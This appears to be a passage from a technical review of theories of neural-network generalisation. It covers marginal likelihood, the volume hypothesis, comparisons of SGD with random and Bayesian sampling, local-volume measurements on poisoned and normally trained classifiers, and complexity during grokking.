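For a network that either fits or does not fit each label, P(U) is the marginal likelihood Z. A higher Z gives a lower PAC-Bayes bound on error, but the model with the lower bound does not necessarily have the lower error. Choosing between architectures by their values of Z can therefore pick the worse one. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which the bound based on P(U) nevertheless captured the effects of architecture, data complexity and training set size well.

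Lotfi and colleagues examined this problem in a second 2022 paper, on marginal likelihood and model selection. Z measures how well the prior predicts all the training labels, while generalisation depends on how well the model predicts after training. Suppose model A gives probability 0.9 to each of 1,000 correct labels, so encoding them takes 152 bits. Model B starts with a poor prior and gives probability 0.25 to each of the first 100 correct labels, but then learns to give 0.99 to each of the other 900, for a total of 213 bits. A has the higher marginal likelihood by a factor of 2⁶¹, yet B will predict the next label better.

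A prior that is too broad has a similar effect. If the data determine 1,000 weights precisely, doubling the width of a broad prior on each of them reduces Z by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The posterior hardly changes, so the predictions stay almost the same. Wilson finds this kind of dependence on the prior in a well-known textbook example, where every coefficient has the same prior and Z is highest for a polynomial of intermediate degree. With a prior that shrinks the higher coefficients, Z could be highest for a polynomial of arbitrarily high degree.

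Lotfi and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, which counts only the bits needed to predict the rest of the data given the first part. In the example with 1,000 labels, leaving out the first 100 reduces A's total to 137 bits and B's to 13, so B scores better.

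## Whether training finds behaviours in proportion to their prior probability

The PAC-Bayes and Guess and Check guarantees apply to a network picked at random from all the weights that fit the data, but in practice networks are trained by gradient descent. If gradient descent finds each behaviour about as often as random sampling would, prior probability helps to explain why trained networks generalise. Otherwise, training may rarely find the behaviours that fill most of weight space.

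The two methods can differ even for the neuron with two inputs. Given the training points (1, 1) with answer +1 and (−1, −1) with answer −1, random sampling returns AND or OR 29 per cent of the time, matching their share of the region's prior probability, and a copy of x₁ or x₂ otherwise. Gradient descent instead starts from Gaussian weights and minimises the logistic loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no answers. Every step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, so their difference stays fixed while their sum keeps growing and b shrinks towards zero. After enough training, the neuron copies whichever input had the larger weight at the start, so gradient descent never ends at AND or OR.

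### Versions of the volume hypothesis

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022, in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. They suggested that networks generalise because good solutions occupy larger volumes of weight space than bad ones. Pakman and colleagues use a similar definition, which concerns only the weights with zero training error and leaves open how training moves among them. Scherlis and Belrose discuss versions that also make a claim about gradient descent:

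- Strong version: training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior, whose density is proportional to ρ(θ)e^(−L(θ)), where ρ is the prior density and L the loss. Among solutions with the same loss, only prior probability matters.
- Basin version: training may favour some weights over others within a low-loss region, but it reaches each region with a probability proportional to the region's prior probability.
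- Ratio version: training may also favour some regions over others, but differences in volume outweigh this preference.

Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks. SGLD, the noisy version of SGD, samples from the posterior in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs.

The basin version of the claim depends on what counts as a basin. Without noise, the starting point determines which low-loss region gradient descent reaches. If a basin is the set of all starting points that lead to a region, the claim is true by definition, whatever the region's size. The claim is informative only if it is about the low-loss region itself, whose size local volume measures.

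Suppose a single weight starts at a random point between −1 and 1, and the loss has a valley on each side of zero. The loss is low over a stretch of length 0.2 in the right-hand valley and 0.02 in the left-hand one. Random sampling lands in the right-hand stretch ten times as often as the left-hand one. Gradient descent moves to the low-loss stretch of whichever valley it starts in, so it reaches each stretch half the time. The basin version of the claim that training finds behaviours in proportion to their prior probability holds only if larger low-loss regions are reached from proportionally larger sets of starting points.

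### Volume and density

Scherlis and Belrose separate the two influences with a short calculation. Let μ₀ be the prior and f_t(θ) the density of networks at θ after t training steps, relative to the prior. If f_t(θ) = 5, trained networks are five times as common around θ as untrained ones. The probability that training ends in a region A is

P_t(A) = ∫_A f_t dμ₀ = μ₀(A) × E_A[f_t],

where E_A is the average over the prior restricted to A. Dividing by the same expression for another region B and taking logarithms gives

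log (P_t(A)/P_t(B)) = log (μ₀(A)/μ₀(B)) + log (E_A[f_t]/E_B[f_t]).

The first part is the volume term and the second is the density term. Before training, f_t is 1 everywhere, so the density term is zero. Under the strong version, the density term is also zero at the end of training for any two regions with the same loss. The ratio version requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term for suitable pairs of low-loss regions, such as one that generalises well and one that does not.

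In the example with two valleys, the volume term favours the right-hand valley by log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, and the density term favours the left-hand one by the same amount. For the neuron, the volume term favours the copies over AND and OR by 1.3 bits. The density term also favours the copies, by an amount that grows without limit as training continues, so even the ratio version fails.

In large networks, the ratio version may fail even when volumes differ by thousands of bits, because densities can differ by just as much. Suppose a low-loss region has prior probability 2^(−2,100), roughly the estimate for MNIST in the previous section, and training always ends there. The average of f_t over the region is then 2^(2,100), which leaves room for f_t to differ by thousands of bits between parts of the region. Scherlis and Belrose measured local volumes, which give only the volume term, and they write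 that confirming or refuting any particular version will take more research.

### Why the strong version fails for a quadratic loss

Scherlis and Belrose use a quadratic loss to show that the strong version fails at small scales. For example, the loss L = ½(θ₁² + 4θ₂²) has four times as much curvature along θ₂ as along θ₁. Gradient descent with very small steps multiplies θ₁ by e^(−t) and θ₂ by e^(−4t) over time t, so if both weights start from a standard Gaussian, these factors are also their standard deviations. At t = 3, the standard deviation of θ₁ is e⁹, or about 8,100, times that of θ₂.

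If L is the average loss over n examples, the posterior is proportional to the prior times e^(−nL). Its standard deviations are 1/√(1 + n) and 1/√(1 + 4n), so the larger is never more than twice the smaller. The networks found by gradient descent therefore lie in a much thinner strip than networks sampled from the posterior.

Noise can correct this, but only if it is equally strong in every direction. The variance of each weight then settles in inverse proportion to the curvature, which gives the posterior's ratio of 2. SGD's noise, however, is stronger in steeper directions. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, both weights end up with the same spread, which makes the distribution too wide along θ₂ instead of too narrow.

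Networks this close together usually behave almost identically, so an uneven spread within a small region, which the basin version allows, has little effect on behaviour. Experiments are needed to test whether training finds different behaviours in proportion to their prior probability.

### Counting the functions that training finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues counted how often training produced each function. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. They then recorded the network's answers on 100 test images as a string of zeros and ones, and treated that string as the network's function. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible strings. They repeated the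 procedure a million times, each time from new random weights.

Guess and Check could never fit 10,000 labels, so the comparison used a million functions drawn from the Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide network. The outputs of such a network are jointly Gaussian, so one can condition on the training labels and sample predictions for the test images directly.

The SGD and Bayesian samples were very similar. Their average errors were 1.88 per cent and 1.61 per cent respectively. They had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under each method. Their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

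There is less independent evidence for this agreement than the number of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that the network's errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a whole string can be approximated from the error rates for single images. The comparison therefore depends on about 100 error rates, one per image, most of which are close to zero under both methods because the task is easy.

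The Bayesian estimate also assumes an infinitely wide network. Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that this approximation does not carry over to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to stay close to the infinite-width limit.

They found weaker but still clear correlations for convolutional networks on clothing images and for a recurrent network on film reviews. They had to approximate the Bayesian probabilities for most of these tests, which may account for part of the scatter. Agreement on MNIST improved as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

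Changing the training procedure changes the results but not the Bayesian prediction. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, the average error was 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 images and 2.67 per cent with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches reduced their error to 2.14 per cent. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. They claim that the prior explains why networks with so many weights generalise at all, but not how to make a good network slightly better. The difference between 1.13 and 2.67 per cent is small compared with the 50 per cent error from guessing, although it more than doubles the number of mistakes.

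The discrepancy between training and Bayesian sampling was much larger when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the training labels. The average test error was 13.4 per cent for the trained networks and 5.8 per cent for Bayesian sampling. Training found functions that made up 99.3 per cent of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3 per cent of training runs ended at a function that Bayesian sampling also found.

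Mingard and colleagues explain both results in terms of drainage areas. If the prior probabilities of functions differ by many orders of magnitude, a function with a far larger volume should usually have a larger drainage area too, even if the two are not exactly proportional. Wrong labels make the posterior less uneven, so other influences on training matter more. Mingard and colleagues compare training with evolution, which discovers common RNA shapes first because more sequences produce them. Their argument is heuristic, and the example with two valleys shows that it can fail.

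Scherlis and Belrose also use the volume hypothesis to predict that Adam and similar optimisers should lose some of the preference for simple functions. These optimisers adjust the step size for each weight, which partly cancels the uneven way in which the architecture maps weights to functions. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this explains why they often generalise worse than SGD. In the MNIST results, however, Adam with small batches made fewer errors than SGD, although the two used different loss functions.

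### Random sampling with up to 32 examples

Guess and Check does not assume infinite width, but it works only for tiny datasets. A function picked at random from all possible ones fits 32 yes-or-no labels with probability 2^(−32), or about one in four billion.

Chiang and colleagues used Guess and Check and other gradient-free methods on small image tasks. They compared randomly sampled networks with SGD-trained ones that had a similar loss after correction for weight size. They found similar test errors in the two groups and concluded that the architecture matters more for generalisation than SGD does.

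Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced the result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD. For each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, using LeNet, an early convolutional architecture. With every weight drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, as in the original experiments, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy and random sampling averaged 82.8 per cent. With the standard Kaiming initialisation, which uses smaller weights in layers with more inputs, SGD reached 96.3 per cent.

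Random sampling did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network leaves its classifications unchanged. SGD depends on the scale because large weights give large outputs. Once the network classifies an image correctly by a margin of 20, the gradient of the logistic loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so SGD nearly stops as soon as it fits the data. With smaller weights, SGD continues after fitting the data and moves the boundary between the classes further from the training images.

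Guess and Check accepts any network without training errors, while SGD also finds large margins. The two groups therefore do not fit the data equally well, which could make the comparison unfair to the volume hypothesis. Peleg and Hein dealt with this by stopping well-initialised SGD after one pass through the data, when its margins were similar to those of the random networks. SGD still had higher test accuracy. They also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already fitted every label, and further training raised test accuracy in almost all cases.

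Peleg and Hein then varied the size of three kinds of network, using up to 32 images from MNIST and up to 24 from CIFAR-10. Wider networks generalised better after SGD, but random sampling gained almost nothing from the extra width. The probability that random weights fit the data also stayed the same, so the description length of the zero-error region did not reflect SGD's improvement. In deeper networks, random weights were less likely to fit the data. Deeper networks also generalised worse under random sampling, and worse or no better under SGD. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, but they do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

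Chiang and colleagues had reported that the accuracy of randomly sampled networks improves with width. Their results differ from Peleg and Hein's because the two groups corrected the loss for the size of the weights differently. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by a product of weight norms, which itself changes with width, while Peleg and Hein divided them by the largest rate at which the output changes with the input. At a fixed corrected loss, accuracy rises with width under Chiang and colleagues' correction and falls under Peleg and Hein's. The average accuracy over all networks that fit the training data needs no correction and is nearly constant across widths.

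### Larger training sets

A 2026 study came to the opposite conclusion with more data. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang (not the Yang and colleagues who studied compression) used molecular dynamics, a method for simulating moving atoms, to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, the test performance that took up the most volume at low training loss was similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. They call this the high-entropy advantage. In one example, it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

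Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict, and tested sizes in between. With ten classes, a randomly picked function fits 600 labels with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm on networks in which each weight is +1 or −1. The algorithm estimates g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

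Suppose 1,000 settings have one pair of accuracies and 10 have another. An ordinary random walk would spend 99 per cent of its time among the 1,000. If it instead visits each setting with a probability proportional to 1/g, where g is the number of settings with the same pair of accuracies, each of the 1,000 gets a weight of 1/1,000 and each of the 10 gets 1/10. The weights in each group add up to 1, so the walk spends equal time in both groups.

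g is unknown at the start, but the walk enters the larger group more often at first, so that group's estimate rises faster. Once its estimate is 100 times the smaller group's, which is the true ratio, the walk visits both groups equally often. Pakman and colleagues reduced ln f, which sets how much each visit raises an estimate, from 1 to at most 2^(−17), and flipped between three and nine weights at each step.

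The estimates of g at zero training errors have a sharp peak, so random sampling would almost always give a test accuracy near the peak. With the base network on MNIST, the peak was at 28.5 per cent for 30 training images, 66.6 per cent for 300 and 75.0 per cent for 600. Gradient descent reached 58.7, 83.2 and 88.5 per cent, so its lead over random sampling fell from 30.2 to 16.6 and then to 13.5 percentage points. The table gives this lead, in percentage points, for gradient descent on the full training set and for SGD on small batches.

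| Dataset and network | Full, 30 images | Full, 300 | Full, 600 | SGD, 30 images | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
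| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

All twelve leads shrank between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, four grew, but none by more than the typical spread between training runs. The smallest lead was 5.4 points.

A lead in percentage points also tends to shrink because both methods make fewer errors. On MNIST with the base network, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600, so by this measure gradient descent's advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The results fit Pakman and colleagues' proposal that more data brings the methods together, but reaching the parity reported in the molecular-dynamics study would require extrapolating beyond 600 images. The near-tie that Mingard and colleagues found at 10,000 images fits the same trend, though they used an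 infinitely wide network in place of random sampling.

Noisy small batches are probably not the source of gradient descent's advantage in these experiments, since training on the full set did better in most cases. Binary weights require a special training method, which keeps a real-valued copy of each weight and uses only its sign to compute the output, so the size of the advantage may be different in ordinary networks. Random sampling did better with the wider network in all but one comparison, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Extra depth had mixed effects.

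### Width and depth in theory

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a problem simple enough to prove results about, which is reconstructing a matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The true matrix has low rank, so every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. The model is a product of matrices, W = W_d ⋯ W₁, optionally with an activation function between them. Its depth is the number of matrices, and its width is the size of the inner ones.

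Suppose the learner knows every entry of the rank-1 matrix with rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) except the 0.2. If the completed matrix has rank 1, the missing entry must be 0.4 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.2.

Alexander and colleagues prove that random sampling gets worse as width increases, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data. The proof covers activations with f(−x) = −f(x), such as tanh or no activation at all. The example suggests why. Each entry of W is a sum of many random products, so in a very wide model the four entries behave like independent Gaussian variables, and knowing three of them gives no information about the fourth. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small initial weights can still recover the matrix. Alexander and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that random sampling can generalise worse than gradient descent.

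Depth has the opposite effect. They prove that random sampling improves as the number of factors grows, and becomes perfect in the limit, when there is no activation and the Gaussian prior is rescaled to keep the product's size fixed. A product of many random matrices is close to rank 1, so in the example nearly every sample that fits the three known entries has a fourth entry close to 0.2. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth.

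The result for width can be reconciled with the low error of infinitely wide networks on MNIST. Those networks generalise because similar images get correlated outputs, but Alexander and colleagues test only on measurements orthogonal to all the training measurements, for which the correlation vanishes as the width grows. Their result for depth is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed. Alexander and colleagues suggest that other differences between the networks may have influenced Peleg and Hein's experiment.

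*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a more favourable result for random sampling in ReLU networks. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d closely approximates the target, and a network of width W and depth D is drawn uniformly from all weight settings that lie within fixed limits and fit the data. The probability of a wrong answer on a new input is then at most about wdWD/n for n training examples, ignoring logarithms and constants. This bound grows in proportion to W, even though the number of weights grows with W².

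Buzaglo and colleagues had proved a similar result for weights with a finite set of possible values, where some settings of the large network's weights copy the small network exactly. With continuous weights, an exact copy has probability zero. Madhow and Wang therefore show that the large network still behaves like the small one when its weights differ slightly from those of an exact copy, so the approximate copies have positive volume.

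If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error bound is roughly proportional to Wε, where W is the network's width. At a width of 1,000, the guarantee becomes useless once more than about one label in a thousand is wrong. For a fixed number of examples, the guarantee also weakens as W grows, which is compatible with random sampling performing worse at large width. Neither theorem establishes whether gradient descent finds the same functions as random sampling.

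### Solutions that training cannot reach step by step

Gradient descent changes the weights gradually, and each change has to lower the loss, at least on average. According to the online essay *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, this makes the path to a solution far more important than the solution's immediate surroundings. The essay gives the example of two craters in a loss landscape that look the same near the bottom, but one is isolated and the other has a long valley leading down into it. Gradient descent can reach the crater with the valley from a much larger area.

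The effect could be as large as the differences in volume. Suppose a solution requires each of 100 weights to be in a particular tenth of its prior range. The region has prior probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, or 332 bits. If the loss falls only once all 100 weights are right, training finds the solution only when it starts there, which also has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If each weight lowers the loss as soon as it is right, training can set them one after another and may find the solution almost every time. The volume is the same in both cases, but the density term differs by up to 332 bits.

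The essay cites work on leap complexity, which describes how hard it is to learn a function in small steps. Any function of ±1 inputs equals a sum of products of those inputs. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each product adds one new input to the product before it, so the largest leap is 1. The function x₁x₂x₃ has a shorter formula but a leap of 3, because no single input or pair of inputs gives any information about the answer. With 100 inputs, there are 161,700 possible groups of three, and a search gets no guidance until it tries the right group.

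The essay makes these claims with high confidence but reports no new experiments. Mingard and colleagues measured the outcomes of whole training runs, so their results already include any effect of the path training takes. On easy image tasks with correct labels, that effect was small compared with the range of prior probabilities. It could still be large for functions that a network has to assemble from many parts.

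In a reply published with the essay, Simon Pepin Lehalleur, who works on singular learning theory, agrees that the argument is incompatible with treating SGD as a Bayesian sampler, but doubts that anyone claims SGD is one for realistic models. He expects geometric quantities such as the learning coefficient to help predict which structures form during training. He reads the essay as claiming that the path training takes strongly affects which weights it reaches but has very little effect on which function it learns.

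A direct test would measure each behaviour's drainage area, the set of initial weights from which training leads to that behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating the prior probability of this set, which is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour. Dividing it by the behaviour's own prior probability would give the density factor. To make the estimate, they suggest using the matrix that describes how small changes in the initial weights affect the trained weights.

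### Volume as a consequence of simplicity bias

Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis follows from the idea that networks prefer simple functions, although the two can look like alternatives. Simple functions occupy larger volumes of weight space, so random weights are more likely to produce them. If the true function is simple, the functions that fit the data and generalise well are among those with large volumes.

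They add that volume cannot be the more basic explanation, because whether a function generalises depends on the target, whereas the architecture and the prior alone define simplicity bias. For example, the tanh networks with σ_w = 1 had the same prior whether the target was simple or very complex, but generalised well only when it was simple.

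## Where the measure tracks generalisation and where it does not

If the true function is simple, a network that generalises well should lie in a larger region of weight space than one that fits the same data and generalises badly. Several groups have tested this by measuring volumes around trained networks. The prediction mostly holds for networks trained on the same correct data, or on that data plus wrongly labelled examples. It fails when the better network has seen more data, and the results on late generalisation conflict.

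### Networks trained to fail on new inputs

Ordinary training rarely produces a network that fits the training data and fails on everything else, so Huang and colleagues made such networks on purpose. They set aside a "poison" set of extra examples and minimised

(1 − β) × average of −log p over the training set + β × average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The first term rewards right answers on the training set, and the second rewards wrong answers on the poison set. The poison factor β, which is the share of poison examples in each batch, controls how badly the network generalises. A large enough network can bring both terms close to zero.

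On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a normally trained ResNet-18 classified 97.1 per cent of the test images correctly and a poisoned one 28.2 per cent, although both fitted every training image. Huang and colleagues measured how far the region with loss below 0.1 extended around each network in 3,000 random directions. The regions around good networks had at least 10^(10,000) times the volume of those around bad ones. The ResNet-18 they used on CIFAR-10 had 269,722 weights, and with that many dimensions a region only has to be 9 per cent wider in every direction to have 10^(10,000) times the volume.

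Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the position of the boundary between the classes. On a two-dimensional problem with points arranged in spirals, the poisoned network's boundary ran very close to the training points and left some of them on small islands. A slight change to the weights moved the boundary across these points and raised the loss. The good network's boundary stayed farther from the points. Huang and colleagues then designed a problem where the natural boundary, a circle, had to pass very close to many points. SGD failed to find the circle, as they had expected from the small volume of weights that produce it.

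These measurements compare one good region with one bad region, but there may be far more bad regions than good ones. With ten classes, 10,000 further images can be labelled in 10^(10,000) ways, so the number of bad functions could make up for the small volume of each. Networks made to give wrong answers are also an extreme case. The random-sampling results of Pakman and colleagues suggest that most networks in the zero-error region generalise moderately well, but less well than those found by gradient descent.

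Scherlis and Belrose repeated the poisoning experiment with their ConvNeXt classifier of 3.4 million weights, estimating the volume of the region with small KL divergence from the anchor. The poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume, with or without preconditioning. This was true both on held-out images and on the correctly labelled training images, where the two networks behave almost identically. The overfitting could therefore be detected without the poison set. The comparison still depends on the assumption that the estimator's large errors are similar for both networks.

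For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's only at about step 30,000, around the time its losses on the validation set and the poison set diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose think that the poison term at first only slowed learning, and a network that has learned less has a larger volume. A comparison at step 20,000 would therefore have favoured the worse network, so volume is a useful guide only when the networks being compared fit the data about equally well.

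Fan and colleagues poisoned the training differently, by adding examples with wrong labels to 6,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then measured each network's volume on the original, correctly labelled images. Adding only about 3 per cent of wrong labels noticeably reduced the volume, except in some CIFAR-10 runs with little poisoning. A smaller volume means a longer description, as expected when there are wrong labels to encode. For MNIST, 3 per cent is 180 labels, and if each is chosen at random from the nine wrong classes, encoding them takes at least 570 bits on average with any code.

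### A better language model with a smaller volume

The local volume of Pythia 31M fell throughout training while the model improved. Scherlis and Belrose found that it dropped rapidly at first, then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. The plain and preconditioned estimates followed parallel curves. They had predicted the decline, but also allowed for temporary increases when a network consolidates what it has learned.

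The untrained model has the largest volume and makes the worst predictions, so simpler networks are not always better. But the two-part code also counts the data, whose description gets shorter as the model improves.

Describing the weights of Pythia 31M takes far fewer bits than the model saves in encoding its training data. The final estimate of 1.2×10⁹ bits, spread over about 300 billion training tokens, comes to 0.004 bits per token. The networks in the region may also differ from the anchor by up to 0.01 nats of KL divergence, which would add about 0.014 bits per token if it translated fully into extra loss. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens needs 15.6 bits per token, while one with a loss of 3 nats needs 4.3. This saving of about 11.3 bits per token is hundreds of times larger than the other two figures combined, even with an extremely inefficient code for the weights.

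The decline in volume is consistent with the description-length interpretation but is only weak evidence for it, because almost any measure of how much a network has learned would change in the same direction over the run. A stricter test would compare networks with equal losses, as the poisoning experiments did.

### More data, better networks, smaller regions

Fan and colleagues trained one network on a small part of a dataset and others on larger parts that included it, all with correct labels. They measured every network's volume using the training loss on the small part alone. All the networks fit the small part, so the volume hypothesis predicts that gradient descent on that part will find one of the larger regions. If larger regions also generalise better, the networks trained on more data should have the largest regions.

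The experiments used 500 random directions per network and a loss cutoff of 0.1, or 0.01 for addition modulo 97, where typical losses are much smaller. They were repeated with different starting weights and different selections of data.

On MNIST, a network trained on 60 images reached 67.5 per cent test accuracy, compared with 97.7 per cent for one trained on all 60,000. But the worse network had a much larger volume when the loss was measured on the 60 images. Random steps away from it went further before the loss reached the cutoff than any of the steps away from the better network. The result was the same on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. The networks that generalise best therefore exist in the small dataset's loss landscape, but gradient descent does not find them. This supports the volume hypothesis and contradicts the claim that flatter solutions always generalise better.

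Description length leads to the same conclusion once we account for the amount of data. Suppose the network trained on 60 images takes 50 bits to describe and the one trained on 60,000 images takes 5,000. With δ = 0.05, the Occam bound limits the first network's error to 63 per cent and the second's to 5.8 per cent. The second network has a description 100 times as long but fits 1,000 times as many examples. Someone with only the 60 images has no reason to choose the second network, because those images contain too little information to single it out.

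Fan and colleagues also measured each network on its own training set. On the image datasets, the largest radius r_max that they found followed a power law in the number of training examples D:

r_max ∝ D^α, with α below zero.

The law held across three orders of magnitude.

| Dataset and network | α | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy, all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 67.5% | 97.7% |
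| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 23.0% | 75.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | 63.9% | 88.2% |

On the same dataset, the network that generalised better had the smaller decline. Fan and colleagues suggest that a loss landscape changes less with new data if it already resembles the landscape for all possible data.

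For the fully connected MNIST network, 1,000 times as much data reduces the radius to 28 per cent of its previous value. The network has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units and 235,146 weights, so the volume falls by about 129,000 orders of magnitude, or 430,000 bits. The 60,000 labels take only 199,000 bits uncompressed. Most of the fall therefore cannot be information from the labels, and probably reflects both the estimator's errors and the inefficiency of a local code.

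The exponent also depends on how one measures it. Lowering the loss cutoff to 0.01 changed α for this network from −0.18 to −0.26, and leaving out the scaling of directions by the size of the weights changed it to −0.09. The exponent is not a learning coefficient, because in singular learning theory the tolerance shrinks as 1/D, while here it stays at 0.1. If a network can achieve a loss below 0.1 on all possible data, its region must eventually stop shrinking, so the power law cannot continue forever.

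The spiral problem and modular addition were exceptions. With enough training data, gradient descent sometimes found a smaller region than it did with more data, and there was no power law. Fan and colleagues point out that there may be more of the small regions, and that the differences were no greater than those between runs with different random seeds. The first point is reasonable, but it also means that no measurement around single networks could refute the volume hypothesis.

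When the amount of data was fixed, networks with larger volumes usually generalised better. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights, produced larger volumes and slightly better test accuracy. Small batches had a similar effect on MNIST. Among 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the relationship was noisy and depended on the problem and the amount of data.

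### Grokking

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers first described it in small networks trained on part of a modular arithmetic table. A network might correctly answer the third of the sums modulo 97 that it was trained on, but get most of the others wrong for thousands of passes through the data before suddenly getting them right.

This makes grokking a harder test than Pythia's training or the dataset-size experiments. The training set stays the same and the training loss hardly changes, so a shrinking volume can't be explained by the network having to fit more data or fit it more closely. If the late solution has a shorter description under the prior, its region should be larger.

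Fan and colleagues found the opposite in networks with a single hidden layer. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, test accuracy rose sharply and the volume fell. The decline was steady, even during the long period when test accuracy did not improve. They saw the same decline when they trained on 30, 31 and 33 per cent of the table. Much longer training on MNIST, where test accuracy does not jump late in training, changed the volume only slightly.

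DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured complexity by compression instead. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 and compressed the weights in three steps:

1. Replace each weight matrix by a simpler one of lower rank, if this makes the description shorter.
2. Round the remaining numbers to a grid.
3. Compress the result with the standard program bzip2.

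A search over the rank threshold and the grid spacing found the smallest file that stored a network whose loss differed from the original's by less than 1. Complexity rose while the networks memorised the training data and fell as they generalised. Without weight decay or other regularisation, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised.

The fall in complexity appears only with good compression. When DeMoss and colleagues applied bzip2 directly to the weights, the file size hardly changed during training, because random digits left over from initialisation and SGD made up most of the file. Rounding without the low-rank step gave files about twice as large, and for two of the four arithmetic tasks it did not show the rise and fall in networks trained with weight decay. None of the files was small enough for a useful generalisation bound. For addition, the roughly 2,550 answers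 in the training set take only 2.2 kilobytes uncompressed.

Compression and local volume can disagree because a network's weights can be easy to describe even when small changes to them would alter its behaviour. Suppose 1,000 weights must all lie within 0.01 of zero, and the prior is uniform between −1 and 1. The region has probability 100^(−1,000), which corresponds to 6,644 bits, but a file needs only a few dozen bits to record that all 1,000 weights are zero. Similarly, a 128 × 512 matrix of rank 5 can be stored as about 3,200 numbers instead of 65,536. A step in a random direction changes all 65,536 entries and destroys the low rank, so a network that depends on this structure can have a short file even though its region is small.

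Both lengths are upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, up to the length of the decoder, so one can rise while the other falls. On this reading, the networks become simpler during grokking, but in a way that does not make their behaviour more probable under a Gaussian or uniform prior over weights. Fan and colleagues cite the compression results to explain why networks in their small regions generalise well. However, the two groups used different architectures, tasks and training settings, and neither measured both quantities on the same network.

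*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* estimates the learning coefficient, λ, for networks trained on addition modulo 53. Each network has one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their inputs. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved, although the estimate used only the training data. The total curvature of the loss also peaked and fell, but it began to rise after the networks had generalised, while λ continued to fall.

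In the volume law V(ε) ≈ cε^λ, greater curvature reduces c, so a late rise in curvature could shrink the region at a fixed tolerance even as λ falls. This might reconcile the two sets of results for the period after generalisation. It does not explain why Fan and colleagues saw the volume shrink during the jump, when both λ and the curvature were falling in the other networks.

The same paper derives formulas for λ, but they don't predict the fall, so the evidence for it comes from measurement alone. With p = 53 and K = 1,024 hidden units, the formula for a memorising solution gives at most pK/2 = 27,136, while the formula for a generalising solution gives K(3p − 1)/2 = 80,896, about three times as much. The two values are not strictly comparable, because the first formula treats the input weights as frozen. The paper also notes that λ would be lower if the trained network used fewer distinct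 units, but the network would have to use fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 for the generalising value to drop below 27,136.

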